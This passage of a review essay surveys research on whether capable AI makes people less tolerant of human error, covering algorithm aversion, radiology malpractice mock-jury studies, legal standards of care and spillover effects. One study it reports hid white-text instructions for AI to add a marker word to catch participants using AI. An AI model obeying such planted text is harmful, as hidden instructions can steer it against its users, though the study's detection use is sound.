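People also appear to carry their expectations of humans over to machines. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, asked people to predict how ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do on school mathematics problems. ChatGPT did no worse on problems that people find hard, but participants expected it to do worse. However, a problem's difficulty affected their predictions for AI only about half as much as their predictions for a person. A failure on an easy problem lowered their opinion of the AI more than a failure on a hard one.

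Dreyfuss and Raux then showed 905 current or expectant parents some useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. Some were mistakes a reasonable person might make, like discussing where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. Others were odder, although other parents had rated them no less useful. Of the people who saw the odd mistakes, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the reasonable ones. The participants were judging the chatbot more or less as they would a person who had answered that way, rather than comparing it with an ideal.

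*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) did not find the same effect on use from mistakes on easy tasks. In the experiment, 577 American adults saw ten diagrams made by an AI tool, of which one, three or five were wrong. They then bid to use the tool themselves, earning 50 cents for each correct diagram. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Mistakes on simple diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than mistakes on complex ones.

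The bids fell less than a strict calculation would suggest. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, a chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one mistake in ten and 25 cents after five, but the bids fell by only six cents. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people abandon a machine at the first sign of trouble. But every participant saw the tool make at least one mistake, so the experiment can't show how much the first mistake lowers bids, which is what the perfect-automation idea is mainly about.

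Repeated use may even reverse the double standard. Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* analyzed 221,000 decisions about insulin doses, in which patients could follow an algorithm or their own judgment. Patients' use of the algorithm fell less after it made a mistake than it rose after they made one themselves. In a laboratory experiment, people favored the human when they chose once and the algorithm when they chose repeatedly. Office workers use AI daily, so their situation is closer to that of the insulin patients than to that of someone choosing a forecaster once. Like most of the early experiments, though, Lin's compare the algorithm with the user's own judgment.

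Research on apologies has so far also lacked a human comparison. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) used 162 online participants to compare routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. It did not test whether the same words from a colleague would have earned more forgiveness, which bears more directly on how people treat one another.

### What happens when the machine is plainly better

The most direct challenge comes from MIT experiments, reported in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), that varied how wrong the human and the AI had been. Participants chose between an AI and a human forecaster after learning about earlier errors. They turned away from the AI when its error was large, but this aversion disappeared as the AI's error got smaller or the human's got larger. When both had made the same error, participants did not abandon the AI.

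*Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a fuller account of the experiments, reports that people were put off by an AI that did worse than they would expect of a human, but not by one that only did worse than they had expected of it.

The students' predictions in the soldier-spotting task show why the choice of standard matters. They expected 14 mistakes from the program and 46 from the person. If the program made 25, people who held it to the higher standard for machines would consider it a failure, while people who behaved like the MIT participants would keep using it because it still made far fewer mistakes than they expected from a person. Dzindolet and colleagues had themselves argued in 2001 that people decide whether to use a machine by comparing its reliability with their own, and that they choose badly when they misjudge either. In their experiments, 81% of students relied on their own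 answers even after learning that the machine's were far better. In later work, feedback about the machine's superior performance reduced this tendency.

Algorithm appreciation fits the same account, because it appeared on tasks with a right answer. Logg and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the opposite preference in matters of taste, where people relied on friends rather than software to recommend books, films and jokes. They also cite evidence that people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation to have an operation more often than a computer's. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, describes a similar divide, in which people accept AI more readily for calculation or prediction than for medical, criminal or moral decisions. A gentler standard for humans is probably most secure where people can't easily agree on who performed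 better.

Some of the apparent demand for perfection may be a wish for control. In *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly.

If people do track relative competence, the results that favor a gentler standard for humans come from conditions unusually likely to produce them. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the human's errors were at most about twice the size of the model's. The researchers acknowledge that a large enough advantage must win people over, for instance if they saw the algorithm get every forecast exactly right. A near-flawless system comes close to that on the tasks it does well. If a person makes 46 mistakes in 200 and the system makes two, the person makes 23 times as many, and no one in these experiments saw a gap that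 large.

Even so, the MIT experiments measured only which forecaster people chose. They show that a human forecaster may lose the work, but not whether people start to judge that forecaster's mistakes more harshly.

### Small flaws as signs of a person

Some people go further and suggest that polished AI writing will make small human flaws welcome. A typo in a thank-you note, for example, would be a sign that a person wrote it. The evidence is indirect and mostly shows that people value a message more when they believe it came from a person.

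Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, gave 27 computing students two tutoring sessions by text chat. The students believed that one tutor was human and the other an AI, but the same person was typing in both sessions. They valued the teaching about equally, but in interviews many doubted that an AI could care about them, and some found its praise artificial. The paper also describes earlier studies in which people rated identical messages as less empathic if they thought AI had written them. Messages felt less supportive even when people came to suspect AI without being prompted.

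A flaw could help by removing that suspicion. Suppose half the thank-you notes a manager receives come from AI. One in a hundred of those contains a spelling mistake, compared with one in five of the notes people write themselves. The chance that a note with a mistake is human is then

0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.01) = 95%

A note without a mistake has only a 45% chance of having been written by a person. As AI writing gets cleaner, a mistake becomes stronger evidence that a person wrote the note, so by this reasoning small flaws would become more valuable.

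The signal is easy to fake, though. If people ask their AI systems to add a spelling mistake to one note in ten, the chance that a flawed note came from a person drops to 67%. The argument also depends on what the reader wants from the text. Someone reading a condolence letter wants to know that the sender cared, but the editor wants the percentage to match the table and would take little comfort in learning that a person got it wrong. An informal phrase or an awkward sentence might make readers warm to a colleague, but the tutoring study gives no reason to think a factual error would.

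### What the position predicts as AI improves

Suppose an AI system improves from 46 mistakes in 200 to 14 and then to two, while a person working without AI keeps making 46. If people keep a separate standard for humans, the person's ratings stay the same, and only the AI's rare mistakes look worse. If people consider relative competence when rating forecasters as well as when choosing one, the person's ratings fall as the gap widens from zero to 32 mistakes and then to 44.

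The position allows standards for people to rise when people themselves improve. To test it fairly, researchers would therefore have to tell readers that the person worked without AI and that unaided people in general have not become more accurate. Readers would then judge the same human work beside AI systems of different quality. The position would be wrong if they blamed the person more, or marked the work down further, when the AI had a better record.

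Steady ratings of human work would not be enough to confirm that people keep a separate, gentler standard for humans, because "good" can come to mean "good for a person" while the ratings stay the same. Researchers would also need to ask how many mistakes someone may make before another person should take over the work. If that limit fell as AI improved, people would have become less tolerant of human error, even if they still described it kindly.

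## The case that standards rise only where a machine can check the human

Suppose the editor's colleague runs a report through an AI checker before handing it in. The checker highlights a percentage that doesn't match its table, but the colleague glances at it, decides it's right and leaves it. If the figure turns out to be wrong, most editors would probably mind the error more than if the report had never been through a checker.

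The narrowest of the three positions starts from that reaction. It holds that people still forgive ordinary mistakes, however well AI performs on other work, but judge a person more severely when a machine caught the mistake or would have caught it. In the first case the person dismissed a warning, while in the second the editor can fault them only for not using the tool. Evidence for the first kind of blame is therefore not automatically evidence for the second.

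Nearly all the experiments ask participants to act as jurors in a malpractice case against a doctor. Participants must decide whether the doctor's mistake was acceptable, and researchers can keep that mistake identical while changing what the machine did. These studies therefore measure tolerance for human error more directly than most research on algorithm aversion does, although participants read about a machine instead of working with one.

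### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

In the main experiment, published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird of Brown University and their colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist being sued over a missed diagnosis. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 read about a brain bleed and 682 about a cancer. In the cancer case, the miss delayed treatment and the patient died, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. Everyone then answered a single question, quoted in Cheng and Shroff's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025): "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Answering no meant finding the radiologist liable.

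The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions of the story.

| What the story said about AI | Found the radiologist liable, brain bleed | Found the radiologist liable, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears contain an abnormality | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
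| AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The share of participants who found the radiologist liable was higher when the AI had flagged the abnormality than when the story had no AI, by 16.6 percentage points for the bleed and 13.5 points for the cancer. Chance is unlikely to explain either increase.

When the AI also missed the abnormality, blame did not clearly differ from blame without AI. It was 6.3 points lower for the bleed and 1.7 points lower for the cancer, and both gaps could easily be due to chance. This counts somewhat against the view that standards rise generally. If the mere involvement of AI led people to expect more of doctors, blame should have risen here too. But the test is weak, because an AI that has just missed a bleed doesn't look near-flawless.

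Even when the story involved no AI, more than half the participants found the radiologist liable. People might be much more forgiving of a wrong percentage in a report, but they already show little tolerance for error when a patient has been seriously harmed, so AI can't reduce it much.

### When jurors learn about false alarms

The version with false alarms comes closest to testing whether a belief in flawless machines causes the extra blame. Participants read that the AI had flagged the abnormality and that its false discovery rate was 50%, meaning that half of the scans it flags show nothing wrong. In the bleed case, the share finding the radiologist liable fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. This drop of 24.1 points exceeded the 16.6 points the flag had added, and the result did not differ significantly from the version without AI. In the cancer case, the share fell only from 78.7% to 73.1%, which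 chance could explain. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes as differing in severity.

Bernstein told Brown University that people often fall into "thinking that AI is magic and gets everything perfect." On this account, jurors who hear nothing about the AI's errors assume it makes none, so they see no excuse for a radiologist who contradicted it. If they are told its false-alarm rate, they can see that the radiologist had a reason to doubt it.

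But the rate also changes how sensible the radiologist's decision was. Overruling an alarm is part of the job if the alarm is wrong half the time, but reckless if it is almost always right. A juror who never thought AI was perfect, and had guessed that a tenth of its flags were false, would have good reason to blame the radiologist less on learning that the true figure was half. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to record what jurors assumed beforehand. It would also help to test a version of the story in which only 1% of flags were false. If jurors already assume the machine is perfect, blame in the bleed case should stay at about 73% in that version.

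A false discovery rate of 50% also sounds worse than it is. Suppose an AI reads 2,000 scans, of which 100 show a bleed, and is right on 95% of the scans with a bleed and 95% of those without. It flags 95 of the real bleeds, but also 95 of the 1,900 healthy scans. Half of its flags are false, even though it read 95% of the scans correctly. A defense lawyer would quote the 50% false discovery rate, while a plaintiff's lawyer would quote the 95% accuracy. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University and one of the researchers, said in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that simple figures such as false positive rates can greatly influence how juries see liability.

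The belief that machines are flawless doesn't explain the effect of the other disclosure as easily. Some participants read that the AI had missed the abnormality too and that its false omission rate was 1%, meaning that only one in a hundred of the scans it clears contains an abnormality. Although that describes a good machine, blame fell from 50.0% to 34.0% for the bleed and from 63.5% to 56.4% for the cancer. Baird's team thinks that any reminder of a machine's imperfection may make people more lenient toward the doctor. It seems at least as likely that participants thought a bleed must be hard to see if such a reliable system had missed it. In that case, a near-flawless machine would reduce the blame on people who made the same mistake as it did, and increase it only for those it contradicted.

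### Reading the scan twice

In 2026 several of the same researchers tested a different remedy in a Nature Health study with 282 participants. In the case they judged, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The doctors want to give a drug that would make any bleeding worse, so the patient first has a brain scan. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees the flag and still reports no bleeding. The drug leaves the patient with irreversible brain damage. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that before judging, participants read that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in such circumstances.

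For half the participants, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. For the others, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again after seeing its result. (Swedish double reading uses two radiologists.) In the first group, 106 of 142 people (75%) found the radiologist liable, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the second.

The radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times, so accuracy alone gave the second group no reason to be kinder. They may have been rewarding effort, independence, or both. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an early version of the study, says that giving an opinion before using the AI may have been what counted. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*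 notes that the study did not explore the reasons. Double reading brought blame back to roughly the 56% found in the earlier study's story without AI.

This protection takes time. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein described a trade-off between longer reading and lower liability that each practice has to settle for itself. It is also unknown whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI had missed the abnormality too. Without some protection of this kind, radiologists have a reason to accept flags they doubt. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Baird told Penn State, adding that this caution leads to anxiety and further tests for patients.

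### Doctors who reject the machine's advice

Similar experiments on treatment decisions began earlier. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system advised either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

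The doctor who accepted advice to give the standard dose got the highest rating, 5.77, and the doctor who rejected the same advice got the lowest, 3.87. That 1.90-point gap overstates the penalty for rejecting the AI's advice, because the second doctor also gave an unusual dose. A cleaner comparison keeps the dose the same and changes only what the AI recommended. Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany, so this comparison is possible for four groups.

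| Who judged the doctor | Doctor gave the standard dose: AI for it, AI against it | Doctor gave the unusual dose: AI for it, AI against it |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77, 4.55 | 5.09, 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45, 5.03 | 5.16, 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24, 4.94 | 4.80, 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03, 5.79 | 6.07, 5.31 |

In 2020, potential jurors rated a doctor 1.22 points lower for going against the AI's advice, whichever dose the doctor gave, and 0.68 points lower for giving the unusual dose. They therefore gave the AI's advice nearly twice the weight of medical custom. They were also lenient toward the AI's errors, since the two doctors they rated highest were the ones who had followed advice that turned out badly.

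Tobia and colleagues predicted that the pressure to accept AI advice would grow as doctors used AI more. In the 2023 American sample, however, the penalty for going against the AI's advice was 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier figure. The size of the fall is uncertain because the two samples came from different survey panels and the wording of the question differed slightly. Still, the results show no sign that people became stricter with doctors who overruled AI, even though AI had improved a great deal between the two surveys.

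Expertise made the German physicians more lenient overall, but they still penalized a doctor for going against the AI's advice when the doctor had also departed from standard practice. German courts rely on court-appointed medical experts, who are drawn from physicians like these. On average, the physicians rated the doctor's decisions 0.67 points more reasonable than the Americans of 2023 did. When the doctor gave the standard dose against the AI's advice, their ratings fell by only 0.24 points, a drop that chance could explain. When the doctor gave the unusual dose, the AI's opposition lowered their ratings by 0.76 points.

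### What the mock trials leave out

None of these experiments included a warning from a human colleague. A radiologist who overruled a correct warning from another radiologist might face as much extra blame as one who overruled the software. People would then be blaming the radiologist for dismissing a warning, whoever gave it, and AI would matter mainly because it gives more warnings than colleagues do and records each one. The editor's annoyance about the highlighted percentage fits this explanation, because a colleague's pencil mark in the margin would have made the mistake look just as bad.

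None of these studies includes an AI that would have caught the mistake if someone had switched it on. That half of the position relies on the psychology of easily imagined alternatives and on legal argument. To test it, an experiment could describe a case in which the patient's lawyer later runs the old scan through the software. The radiologist would not have ignored any AI warning, so any extra blame would come from knowing that a machine could have found the bleed.

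*Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality on an image and lay jurors can see it, they find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. Everyone in the mock trials knew that the patient had a bleed or a cancer, and this hindsight probably helps explain why blame was so high even without AI. Hindsight alone can't explain the differences between versions, because all the participants had it. But an AI flag may strengthen its effect, because the flag is evidence that the bleed was visible at the time, so participants no longer have to wonder whether any radiologist could have seen it.

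Participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. Mock jurors did so in *Diverging Decisions?*, which analyzed 220 people who had deliberated in 49 juries. Discussion might lead a jury to notice that the flag is weaker evidence than it seems, but it could just as easily magnify the flag's effect. If 12 people were drawn at random from those who judged the bleed case, the chance that at least seven would start out against the radiologist is 56% without AI and 92% with the AI's flag. If each jury adopted its initial majority's view, a 17-point gap between individuals would become a 36-point gap between verdicts.

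Real trials differ in other ways that could reduce the effect. Each side calls experts, and a competent defense would tell the jury about false alarms. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind, so jurors' reactions still matter in those cases.

### How a machine's record could become the legal standard

Jurors' feelings about a radiologist matter more if they have a legal basis. Negligence depends on the standard of care, the level of performance the law expects of a reasonable professional. Courts usually base that level on what others in the profession do. If radiologists generally work without AI, a radiologist who does the same has a good defense.

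The best-known American case against relying on custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. Two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off the Atlantic coast. Neither tug had a working radio, which would have received warnings of the storm. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court still held the owners of these two responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available safeguard.

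Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, extend this reasoning to diagnosis. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better than doctors at a diagnostic task, malpractice law will require doctors and hospitals to use it as part of the standard of care. A doctor who then overrides the system takes "a terrible malpractice risk", because the system was more likely to be right, so the safest course is to defer. Demand for human diagnosticians shrinks, and with it the supply of people able to notice when the machine is wrong. To prevent this, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau would make meaningful participation by a physician part of the standard of care too, even though paying for both the doctor and the machine would be expensive.

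Under this argument, a court would ask why a radiologist had not used the software, or had overruled it. It would not expect the radiologist to see as well as the software unaided, and a miss that the software shared would be as forgivable as before. This is a legal version of the narrow position, and unlike the mock trials, it covers mistakes that a machine would have caught.

American courts have traditionally deferred to custom more in medicine than in other trades, which limits how far a case about tugs applies to doctors. In May 2024, the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many judges, approved its first restatement of malpractice law (Medical Economics, 2025). Under the new standard, doctors must be as careful, skilled and knowledgeable as a competent provider of the same kind would be in similar circumstances, and juries may override customary practice (epocrates,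 *Malpractice*, 2025). *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* cautions that states may adopt it at different times and to different degrees. The new standard still compares doctors with other providers, so a machine's accuracy would raise it only by changing what competent doctors do.

English law protects doctors more explicitly. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must have a logical basis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, uses these cases to answer Froomkin and colleagues. Berz argues that negligence means failing to make a reasonable choice, and that a choice can be reasonable even when a machine does better on average. The average may hide systematic harm to minority groups, and a doctor can't sensibly weigh advice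 from a system that gives no reasons. On this view, a duty to use or follow AI arises only once health institutions have endorsed a tool and doctors have enough information to judge its outputs.

*Bolitho* still leaves some room for Froomkin's argument. Berz notes that judges have questioned doctors' failure to use available diagnostic technology when a small chance of serious harm made that choice illogical. A cheap, well-tested AI reader would make such a failure harder to defend. But in its legal statement on AI harms, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concludes that the professional test in *Bolam* still applies and that courts will need expert evidence of what a reasonable professional would have done, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

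*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes a transitional period in which doctors do not yet customarily use medical AI and are not yet negligent if they don't. A doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for rejecting a right one. The first claims that name AI as a possible factor have reached NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's health service. If earlier imaging technology is any guide, more will follow quickly. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites Berlin's figures for the Chicago area, where the first lawsuit came more than ten years after ultrasound was introduced, eight years after CT and four years after MRI.

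The review advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason other than that the system made it. Like the second reading in the mock trial, such a note would give a court evidence that the doctor had thought about the case. These legal tests don't measure accuracy, so that evidence could matter even though the note would not make the diagnosis more accurate.

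### The person nearest the mistake

So far the machine has mostly been right and the human wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone" describes systems in which the human takes the blame even when the machine may be at fault. In Elish's account, the human operator of a complex system absorbs blame for an accident as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) describes such an accident as not entirely in the operator's control.

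In Elish's aviation example, regulators certify an autopilot, but no certificate covers the interaction between the autopilot and the pilot. When that interaction causes an accident and the autopilot worked as certified, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse whose job has become checking a medical chatbot. If the chatbot recommends a medicine the patient should not have, the nurse is blamed for not catching it.

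*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) gives two reasons why people blame the person closest to an accident. The operator's failure to step in is the easiest part for observers to see, and the operator is often the easiest person to sue. The paper suggests distinguishing fair blame from scapegoating by asking whether the person could practically have acted differently and understood the situation well enough to do so. By that test, it is probably fair to blame the radiologist who looked straight at a flagged scan, but probably not a nurse who has seconds to approve each of several hundred chatbot answers.

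The experiments support Elish only in part. In the NEJM AI study, the radiologist did not receive extra blame when the AI also missed the abnormality, as we would expect if people simply blamed the nearest human for a machine's failures. But participants answered questions only about the radiologist, so the study could not show how they would have divided the blame among the radiologist, the hospital and the software company.

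In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, 199 mock jurors divided the fault for accidents involving generative AI, such as a scam that used a cloned voice. At first, 36% of them assigned some of the fault to the AI system itself. The jurors then learned that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the company that deployed the system, its user and the victim. In 27 to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim instead of the company.

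*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* supports the same conclusion. It found that people assign extra responsibility to a human with an AI teammate. The effect held across four experiments with 1,801 participants, even when people were judging themselves and the story made clear that they had done nothing wrong. The radiologist's case may have come out differently because the radiologist had an independent task, reading the scan, and could make ordinary mistakes in doing it. When a person's whole task is to catch the machine's mistakes, every mistake that gets through looks like their own.

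Contracts can push liability in the same direction. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, a case about heart-screening software, the clinic kept final responsibility under the license for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. The court therefore held that the developer owed no duty of care on those matters, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*. The law firm suggests that companies state in marketing and training that their tools only assist independent medical judgment, which could reduce the companies' risk of being sued. Sheppard told AJMC that software companies usually have little exposure in these cases, "leaving individual practitioners in hospitals holding the bag."

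## Whether using AI makes people judge others more harshly

Suppose the editor finishes a clean AI draft and then opens a colleague's unrelated report, which no software has checked. If standards rise generally, the editor should judge the colleague more harshly than on a day without the AI draft. The other two positions predict no change, because the colleague is human and no machine has found a mistake in the report.

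A spillover is a change in how people treat one another caused by an earlier interaction with an AI. Several research groups have looked for spillovers in the past few years, and most have found one. They disagree about what spills over, and some of the effects would make people more lenient.

### Harsher ratings after working with an AI

*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,261 people recruited online. Each participant spent two and a half minutes in a text chat with a partner, thinking up a funny caption for a photo. Some believed the partner was an AI, and others believed it was another participant called Alex. The ten best captions had a chance of winning $25. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, a caption by a different participant, "Taylor", which read "Im [sic] bearly full!"

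People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor a lower rating. In the first experiment, the gap was d = 0.24, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. In the second, participants rated the caption twice, once for Taylor to see and once for the researchers alone, and d was 0.24 for the public rating and 0.21 for the private one. These effects are small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had worked with "Alex" would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the partner had made no difference.

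Alex and the AI were both OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers had only adjusted Alex's instructions so that the replies read like a person's. Another 946 people rated the captions from both groups and found them equally funny, so better jokes from the AI can't explain why participants turned against Taylor. The experiment therefore doesn't show that good machine work makes human work seem worse. Beliefs about AI might still have played a part, since someone who thinks an AI can produce endless captions may expect more of the next one.

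Tey and colleagues looked for an explanation in the conversations. Participants were more demanding toward the AI than toward Alex, by about half a standard deviation, and treated it more as a tool. They showed less warmth, had it write more captions and wrote fewer of their own, but they were no less polite. The researchers suggest that participants carried this demanding attitude over to Taylor. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so their explanation still needs a separate test.

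The experiments had no group that worked alone, so we can't tell whether working with an AI made people harsher or a few friendly minutes with Alex made them kinder. The distinction may matter little in an office where AI replaces conversations with colleagues, since people could end up harsher either way. It matters more for an editor who uses AI for work that nobody used to discuss, because the AI isn't replacing any conversations.

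It's also unclear how long the effect lasts, because participants rated Taylor's caption immediately. Tey and colleagues suggest that a "cool down" period before an important evaluation might help. The effect was no weaker among people with more experience of chatbots, so familiarity alone may not remove it.

### A forgotten test

*How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) came closer to measuring tolerance for human error, because its participants had to respond to a real lapse, whereas Taylor's caption was at worst a weak joke with a missing apostrophe. The participants, Americans with supervisory jobs, first used ChatGPT to write a public statement for a toy company whose product had made children ill, and then to discuss whether the company should warn its customers at the risk of collapse. The researchers told some of them to praise ChatGPT's answers, some to express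 anger, some to tell it that it should be ashamed, and some to stay neutral.

Each participant then had five minutes to answer an email from a subordinate, Jamie, who admitted forgetting a critical testing step for a product already on the market. They had to reply in their own words, as they would in real life. To catch people who used AI anyway, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to include the word "oblivious". They discarded the 19 replies that contained it, which left 151.

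| What the email to Jamie expressed | After praising ChatGPT | After blaming ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 1.38 | 2.21 |
| Hostility | 1.21 | 2.08 |
| Disappointment | 1.61 | 2.78 |

The gap in negative emotion is about 0.7 standard deviations, roughly three times the effect in the caption experiments. But this gap is between people who blamed and people who praised, and the paper reports no such difference between blaming and staying neutral. Praise softening the emails may have contributed as much to the gap as blame hardening them. Participants were also told to scold ChatGPT, and writing an angry email isn't the same as deciding to discipline Jamie.

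The result raises the possibility that better AI makes people less harsh. If scolding an AI puts people in a mood to scold colleagues, an AI that keeps getting things wrong would be the worst kind for colleagues. An editor whose AI drafts are clean has little to complain about and might open a colleague's report in a better mood. Bernays and colleagues didn't vary how well ChatGPT performed, so their study can't show whether this happens. A near-flawless system could also raise the editor's standards, which would partly offset the better mood.

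### Cooperation after a game with a bot

Larger experiments have looked at cooperation. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, had 4,171 American adults play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Participants played ten rounds with a partner they believed was either a bot or a person, then ten more with a new partner who really was a person.

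The first partner was always a simple program that either cooperated every time, defected every time, chose at random, or copied the other player's last move (tit for tat). Harrell and Traeger could therefore separate the effect of believing that a partner was a bot from the effect of the partner's behavior.

Both mattered. In the first experiment, participants' odds of cooperating with the new person were about half as high after playing a bot as after playing a supposed human (an odds ratio of 0.48). This result is flawed because participants who had just played a bot were also more likely to suspect that the new partner wasn't real. In the second experiment, Harrell and Traeger paired people at random instead of matching those who had had the same kind of first partner. The difference in suspicion disappeared, and the odds ratio was 0.74, a more reliable figure that still shows a clear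 drop.

The first partner's conduct had a larger effect, at least initially. In the second experiment, the odds of cooperating with the new person were 1.93 times as high after a partner who played tit for tat as after one who chose at random. The benefit was about the same whether participants thought this partner was a bot or a person. Since the two effects didn't depend on each other, they can be multiplied:

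0.74 × 1.93 = 1.43

By this calculation, someone with a 50% chance of cooperating after playing a human who chose at random would have a 43% chance after playing a bot that chose at random and a 59% chance after playing a bot that used tit for tat. The increase in cooperation after the tit-for-tat bot faded by about the fifth round, while the decrease after a partner who always defected took a few rounds to appear and then lasted.

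These games measure cooperation, not tolerance for error, because a player who defects hasn't made a mistake, but the results bear on the editor's case through empathy. Before the first game, people who expected to play a bot reported less concern for their partner and less effort to see things from the partner's side. Adjusting for this moved the odds ratio for cooperating with the next person from 0.74 to 0.82, so lower empathy explains perhaps a third of the drop in cooperation. An editor who has spent the morning with software may likewise be slower to imagine why a tired colleague copied the wrong figure.

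Pisch, Undorf and colleagues (2025) tested a modern chatbot in a smaller laboratory experiment, reported in *Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality*. They had 158 people solve a language task with either a human or an AI assistant, then measured how generously they shared money. Working with the AI reduced generosity and worsened related attitudes, but only among women, apparently because they came to doubt that the assistant meant well. With so few participants, a result confined to one subgroup could easily be due to chance. Harrell and Traeger studied 26 times as many people and found that gender made no difference to the effect of playing a bot.

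### Thinking about AI without using it

AI may affect how people judge humans even if they don't use it. The hiring survey by Florian Stoeckel and colleagues, which the University of Exeter has described, asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries about their own risk of discrimination. The researchers varied only the order of the questions, and thinking about AI recruiters first made people more worried about human ones.

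The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports the reverse effect as well, that people who thought about human recruiters first were less worried about AI. Stoeckel's explanation for both results is that people compare humans with AI, so AI draws attention to human bias, and human bias makes AI look more impartial.

Another possible explanation is that survey respondents often keep a second answer close to their first. Suppose people would rate the risk of discrimination at 6 out of 10 for AI and 4 for humans if asked about each separately. Someone who has just given AI a 6 might give humans a 5, and someone who has just given humans a 4 might give AI a 5. Worry about humans would rise when AI came first, and worry about AI would fall when humans came first, as in the survey, without anyone comparing their merits. If people worried more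 about humans than AI to begin with, this explanation would fail and Stoeckel's would look much stronger.

The university's two accounts give the direction of the shifts but not their size. In a survey this large, even a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect on Taylor's rating, would be statistically significant. Respondents also judged a risk they imagined, and no recruiter in the survey had made an error. At most, the survey shows that raising the subject of AI makes people expect more bias from human decision-makers. That could affect tolerance for error, since someone who expects bias may be quicker to see it in an honest mistake.

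AI may also make people less willing to wait. *Time is shrinking in the eye of AI* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that when people believed they were dealing with an AI agent, they thought more readily of fast processing, which made delays feel longer and their choices more impatient. The experiments studied consumers dealing with agents such as sales assistants and financial advisers, not people judging colleagues. But human error usually takes time to fix, because someone has to find the mistake and redo the work. An editor who is used to getting a corrected AI draft in seconds may therefore be more annoyed when a colleague's wrong percentage takes an afternoon to correct, even if the editor's standard of accuracy hasn't changed.

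### Whether people start to seem like machines

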